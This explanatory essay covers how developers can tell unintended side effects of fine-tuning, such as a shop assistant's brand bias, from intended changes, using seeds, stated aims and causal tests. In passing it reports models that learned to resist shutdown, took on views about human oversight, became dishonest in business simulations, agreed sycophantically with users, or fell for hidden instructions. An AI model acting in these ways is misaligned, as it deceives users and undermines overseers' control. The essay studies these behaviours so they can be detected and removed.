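The shop could fine-tune five new assistants on the same replies with different seeds and collect 1,000 answers from each. Suppose the assistants name the brand in 5%, 6%, 7%, 5% and 6% of their answers. The average is 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8% to 6.8%. The whole interval is well above the base model's 2.5%, so the bias comes from the fine-tuning recipe rather than from a particular seed.

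Now suppose the rates are 5%, 3%, 8%, 2% and 4%. The average is 4.4%, but the interval runs from about 1.5% to 7.3%, which includes the base model's rate. Much of this spread must come from the seeds, because sampling 1,000 answers from a model with a rate near 5% gives a standard error of only 0.7 points. The recipe may still favour the brand on average, but these five runs aren't enough to be sure.

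The 5,000 answers in that second case come from only five training runs, so they are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about the recipe. Pooling them for a z-test against the base model's 1,000 answers would be a mistake, because the test would treat them as independent and give a misleadingly convincing z of about 2.8.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from both seeds and test questions. It randomly samples the trained models and the questions, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the average. It does this many times, and the spread of the averages gives the estimate. With only three or five seeds, though, this estimate will be rough.

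Many studies of side effects don't include this check. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their eight models once on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control with the same seed on the same prompts with harmless answers. These controls help show that the answers matter, but not how much the difference would vary with other seeds. Pope and colleagues repeated their search three times and got very similar AUCs on average, but they searched the same modified models each time. Their results show that the audit is repeatable, but don't show whether another round of training would cause the same side effects.

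The test on 2,000 new answers is enough for the shop to decide whether to keep using this assistant. If it wants to attribute the bias to the training replies, or hopes to remove the bias by training again, it needs to retrain with several seeds. That is affordable with LoRA and a few thousand short replies. A company that has spent months training a large model usually can't repeat the process five times, so its evidence may apply only to the model it has.

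## How can an unintended bias be told from the intended change?

The shop's assistant now names one brand more often and gives shorter answers. Both changes are real, so comparing the two models cannot show which change the shop wanted.

A rival shop might fine-tune the same chat model on identical replies, with the same seed, because a kettle maker pays it to promote the brand. The two assistants would have exactly the same weights, so every comparison with the base model would give the same result. But the rival wanted the extra brand mentions, so in its case they are part of the intended change. Telling the two cases apart requires a written record of what each shop intended.

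### Stating the aim in advance

The statement should cover what the training should change, where, and what should stay as it was. The shop might write:

- Answers should get shorter, from about 150 words to about 50.
- This applies to customers' questions about products, orders and deliveries. Safety instructions should stay complete.
- Facts about prices and stock should stay correct, and the mix of products that the assistant recommends should stay the same.

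The shop should write this before it starts searching, because someone who has just found a brand bias can easily decide that the brand is a good one and that the change was more or less what they wanted.

With this statement, the brand bias is clearly off-target. But many developers would have written only "make the answers shorter without making them wrong", which doesn't mention recommendations. No statement can list everything, so some changes will be neither wanted nor ruled out. Four tests can help with these changes: scope, source, counterfactual and separability.

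*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also divides the effects of training into intended and unintended behaviours, but it counts a behaviour as unintended only if it comes from signals that neither people nor leading language models can spot in the data. This definition is too narrow for the shop, because if half the replies in its training data had named the brand, anyone could have predicted the bias, but the shop still wouldn't have wanted it.

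### Scope

A shift in behaviour is more likely to be a side effect if it appears on prompts that the training was not meant to affect. The research institute Ai2 included 220 prompts in Tulu-3's training data to teach the model who had made it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that Tulu-3 sometimes also names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models. Ai2 presumably did not intend this. The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models also look like a side effect, because they spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

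The test is less useful for the shop. Customers' requests for recommendations are among the prompts the shop wanted to affect, so the brand bias is within the intended scope. The brevity probably extends beyond that scope. The assistant would probably write shorter poems too, much as the Gemma model trained to assume a female user gave short answers on most subjects. The test works best when the training had a narrow purpose, because hardly any prompt is out of scope for a general chatbot.

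### Source

A bias is probably a side effect if it comes from a feature of the data or reward that was incidental to the aim of the training. A feature is incidental if the training would have served its purpose equally well without it. For example, the brand names in the shop's replies are incidental to brevity, because a reply that recommends a different kettle can be just as short.

Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF that looks for such features. It starts from one odd answer and works backwards:

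1. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings.
2. A language model describes the odd answer in the same way and picks the descriptions most responsible for the problem.
3. TURF finds the 1,000 training-answer descriptions closest to these in meaning, and counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur most often alongside them.
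4. It compares these counts with the features of the odd prompt. The feature whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

For example, Tulu-3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. TURF's count for formal and elaborate vocabulary was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. The model had learned to treat elaborate words as a signal for code, though they were irrelevant to teaching it to code.

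A count like this shows only a correlation. One way to test for a causal link is to change the suspected feature in a prompt without changing the prompt's meaning. In one of Tulu-3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the answers use a Python module called sympy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems, Tulu-3 used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it couldn't run Python and often made up the results.

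The shop could count the product names in its replies. Suppose staff wrote most of the replies during a promotion, and the brand accounts for 40% of the kettles they mention but only 10% of kettle sales. The promotion is then a plausible source of the bias, unrelated to brevity. If the shop finds no imbalance, the data could still be responsible, because a word count can't detect subliminal learning.

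#### Splitting a reward into named parts

For preference training, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for the source before training begins. They start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising distance from the original model, π₀. The ideal final model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

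where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of separate terms for concepts such as brevity or playfulness, the change in log-probability is a sum too:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here cᵢ scores how clearly the answer shows concept i, and K(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shop had used preference training to get shorter answers, and the reward made short answers 4 times as likely. Suppose it also made answers that mention the brand 2.5 times as likely, which the shop did not want. A short answer that mentions the brand would become 10 times as likely before normalisation. On a natural logarithmic scale, that increase is about 1.4 for brevity plus 0.9 for the brand.

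The equation assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which may not be true of real rewards. Naming a single kettle, for example, also makes a response briefer, so some of the change could belong to either term.

Bhalla and colleagues found the concepts by using a sparse autoencoder to identify groups of features that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They did this for Dolci, a public preference dataset, then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on it and measured which features had changed in its answers. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. These are strong results, but the prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions may be worse for unrelated prompts.

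The search also found some patterns that nobody would knowingly put in a dataset. In Dolci, the preferred answer sometimes complied with an unsafe request, and the model trained on it did score worse on safety tests. Training on Dolci also made the model go along with users' speculative theories about physics.

### Counterfactual

A more direct test of the cause is to train the base model again on matched data that lacks the suspected feature. If the bias disappears, the feature was responsible.

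About 250 of Tulu-3's training examples ask questions such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, with answers saying that he didn't. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of these examples and of similar questions about real inventors. Either removing the questions with false premises or adding ones with true premises reduced the mistaken denials. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 used to train the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also reduced the denials, so the 250 weren't the only cause.

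*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did the same with models' original training, varying the amount of text about AI used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it.

A matched control can also rule out a suspected cause. When Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 45.4%. Training on secure code instead raised the rate to 47.85%, so the security holes don't explain the increase, even though it looks like emergent misalignment.

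The shop could replace the brand names in its replies so that each brand appears in proportion to its sales, leave everything else unchanged, and train five new assistants with different seeds. It needs several because Ye and colleagues found that some side effects disappeared when they trained on the same dataset again. If the new assistants name the brand in about 2.5% of answers, the imbalance in the replies caused the bias. If the rate stays near 6%, the shop needs another explanation.

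This test identifies what caused an effect, but it can't show whether anyone wanted that effect. The rival shop could replace the names and get the same result, but doing so would ruin the product it was paid to make.

#### Predicting the result without retraining

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to predict side effects from the data alone. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, doesn't change any weights:

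1. The base model reads the training examples. At each layer, the method records the activation at the last token of every example.
2. It averages these over the examples, which gives one vector per layer.
3. It adds a multiple α of each vector to the base model's activations while the model answers test questions.
4. It counts how often the answers show the behaviour of interest.

They tested it on datasets that carried a hidden preference, after people and language models had filtered out any visible sign of the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

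| Preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge predicted none of these effects, so getting the direction right in three cases out of four is progress. The predicted sizes were less accurate. The prediction for Reagan was far too low, as was one for a larger Qwen model, which named pandas 63.4% of the time after fine-tuning, not the predicted 23.2%.

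The New York prediction was in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced the preference for New York even more than the biased dataset did, to 0.8%, so most of the fall seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the biased dataset. The method apparently missed this general effect.

The published predictions may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because Wang and colleagues report the best result from a range of values of α. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which value is best. The shop would gain little from the method in any case, because it took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while LoRA fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds and produced the actual result instead of a prediction. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour it counts.

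A language model can also read the data and guess. The leading model in Ye and colleagues' study scored 86%, but any behaviour that the dataset induced counted as correct. The model picked the intended behaviour in only 57% of trials. When it missed, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also happened to induce. Always giving that answer would have scored 67%, slightly more than the 63% that machine-learning researchers scored. Still, with eight behaviours to choose from, 57% is far better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

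### Separability

If the developer can remove a change and keep the intended gain, the change wasn't necessary for the aim. The false denials about inventors were unnecessary by this test, because in all of Murray and colleagues' versions the models still rejected more than 90% of the questions that really had a false premise.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an independent review of Anthropic's report on that model, quotes the company's account of the business training that had made Opus 4.7 more dishonest. This training also covered dealing with adversarial agents, and Anthropic left all of it out of Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same misbehaviour, but it performed worse because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. The reviewer suspects that leaving out the training also made the model easier to manipulate through instructions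 hidden in material it reads.

Business skill and dishonesty may still be separable. Anthropic removed the whole training programme, which is a blunt way to separate them, and says it is working on training that would improve the skills without the dishonesty. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence than passing it, because a better method might succeed.

#### Training for one change and not the other

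Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods for teaching a model something useful without the broader changes that come with it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at maths, but it also began to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine, and even though it could give the right answer when asked directly. To prevent this, the researchers used a limited set of examples in which the assistant corrects a mistake about a capital city.

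In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. This time the protective data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

In the medical experiment, mixing the protective examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on other subjects. Giving the examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task.

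A KL penalty worked better. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and in a common form of the penalty, training minimises

task loss + λ × Σ p log(p / q)

where p is a token's probability in the fine-tuned model, q is its probability in the base model, and the sum covers the possible tokens. Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty only to the protective examples. For the same performance on the task, it preserved more of the model's earlier behaviour than mixing did. In the medical experiment, it was one of the two best methods, along with direct preference optimization.

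Stronger protection still reduced performance on the task somewhat. Protection worked best on subjects close to the protective examples. Only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with mistakes about common divisors. The maths results varied a lot across six seeds, so the ranking of methods there is uncertain.

The shop would have a further problem because its bias is small. If we treat the assistant's choice of product to name as either the brand or anything else, a rise in the brand's probability from 2.5% to 6% gives a KL divergence of about 0.018, while a rise to 30% gives 0.51. The larger rise is about 8 times the size but gives about 28 times the divergence. A weak KL penalty might prevent a blatant bias but leave the shop's almost untouched. A strong penalty on whole answers would also pull their length back towards the base model's.

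Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove individual stylistic habits, such as using bold text, emoji or tables, that preference training had made more common. They used reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the habit from the reward, and token filtering, which leaves the relevant tokens out of training. Both methods often brought the habits back to about their earlier rates with little loss of accuracy. However, targeting one habit usually reduced the others too, so these habits seem to change partly together.

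They had less success with habits tied to particular prompts. Of the four they tried to reduce, only the invention of links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically significant amount. One of the other three was agreement with speculative physics. The model was already quite sycophantic before preference training, and that training had added little for the method to remove.

### Cases that the tests don't settle

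Some side effects are welcome. Azarbal and colleagues' maths model also got better at finding remainders, a capability its training data never explicitly mentioned. A change in tendency can be welcome too. If the shop's assistant had also stopped pushing expensive warranties, that would still be off-target, because the shop didn't intend it. The shop can keep the change, but it should add it to the statement and test for it. Otherwise the next round of training could remove it without anyone noticing.

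The same shift can also be good in some contexts and bad in others. Bhalla and colleagues' models refused fewer harmful requests after training on Dolci, but also fewer harmless ones.

A change is harder to classify when it follows from the aim but nobody foresaw it. For example, a 50-word answer can't compare five kettles in detail, so some detail has to be lost. The loss would persist under any change to the training replies that kept them short, and no method could remove it without making the answers longer. It therefore makes more sense to call it a side effect of the intended change than a bias. But the need to be brief doesn't determine which details are left out, so if the assistant drops the price and keeps the brand, that choice needs a separate explanation.

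The drawbacks can be large. Some of Tulu-3's training data uses a fixed template that asks for answers like "YES" or "No". When Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into the same style without asking for short answers, Tulu-3 used 70% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 14%. An older Qwen model without this training barely changed. If the shop had known that brevity could make its assistant worse at working out a delivery date, it might have asked for something else. So the right response to an unforeseen drawback is to ask whoever set the aim whether they still want it.

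It can also be unclear whether a bias inherited from a teacher model was intended, because a developer who trains a student on a teacher's answers wants the student to resemble the teacher in some respects but rarely says which. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning learned to reason step by step, as intended, but also picked up views about human oversight. Comparing the student with the teacher can show that a habit was probably inherited, but not whether the developer wanted it. An inherited fondness for pandas would be unintended if the stated goal was to match the teacher at maths, but would count as intended if the goal was to make a smaller copy of the teacher. When the goal is as vague as the second one, the developer has to decide afterwards which habits it wanted, and should acknowledge that it is doing so.

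### Who decides?

The developer is the authority on what it intended, knows how it trained the model, and is responsible for the product. But whether a change is acceptable is a separate question from whether it was intended, and users have a strong claim to a say in what is acceptable.

In its report on Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic was concerned that the model more often presented itself as unconditionally available to people in distress and invited them to come back. The company argued that people in a crisis need concise answers and a clear path to human support, and added instructions to change the behaviour. The reviewer disagreed, arguing that neither Claude nor a friend should always be planning how to hand someone over to professionals, and suspected that the policy was partly meant to avoid blame.

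Anthropic can consult specialists and examine far more conversations than any user sees, so it is better placed to notice a rare but serious harm. But users know whether an answer helped them, and a company has an interest in behaviour that protects it from complaints. The four tests can't resolve their disagreement, because it is about whether the model's behaviour is bad, not about how the model behaves.

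The rival shop is the reverse case because it wanted its assistant to favour the brand. By definition, this bias is not off-target, but the developer's intention doesn't excuse it, since a customer who asks for a good kettle would still object to a paid recommendation. Customers can't detect the preference from a few answers, so they can't complain about it unless the shop tells them.

Publishing the statement of intended changes would help in both cases. The rival would have to disclose the payment or leave it out and mislead its customers. If the original shop discovers its bias and decides it likes the brand after all, the date on the statement will show that it decided this later.
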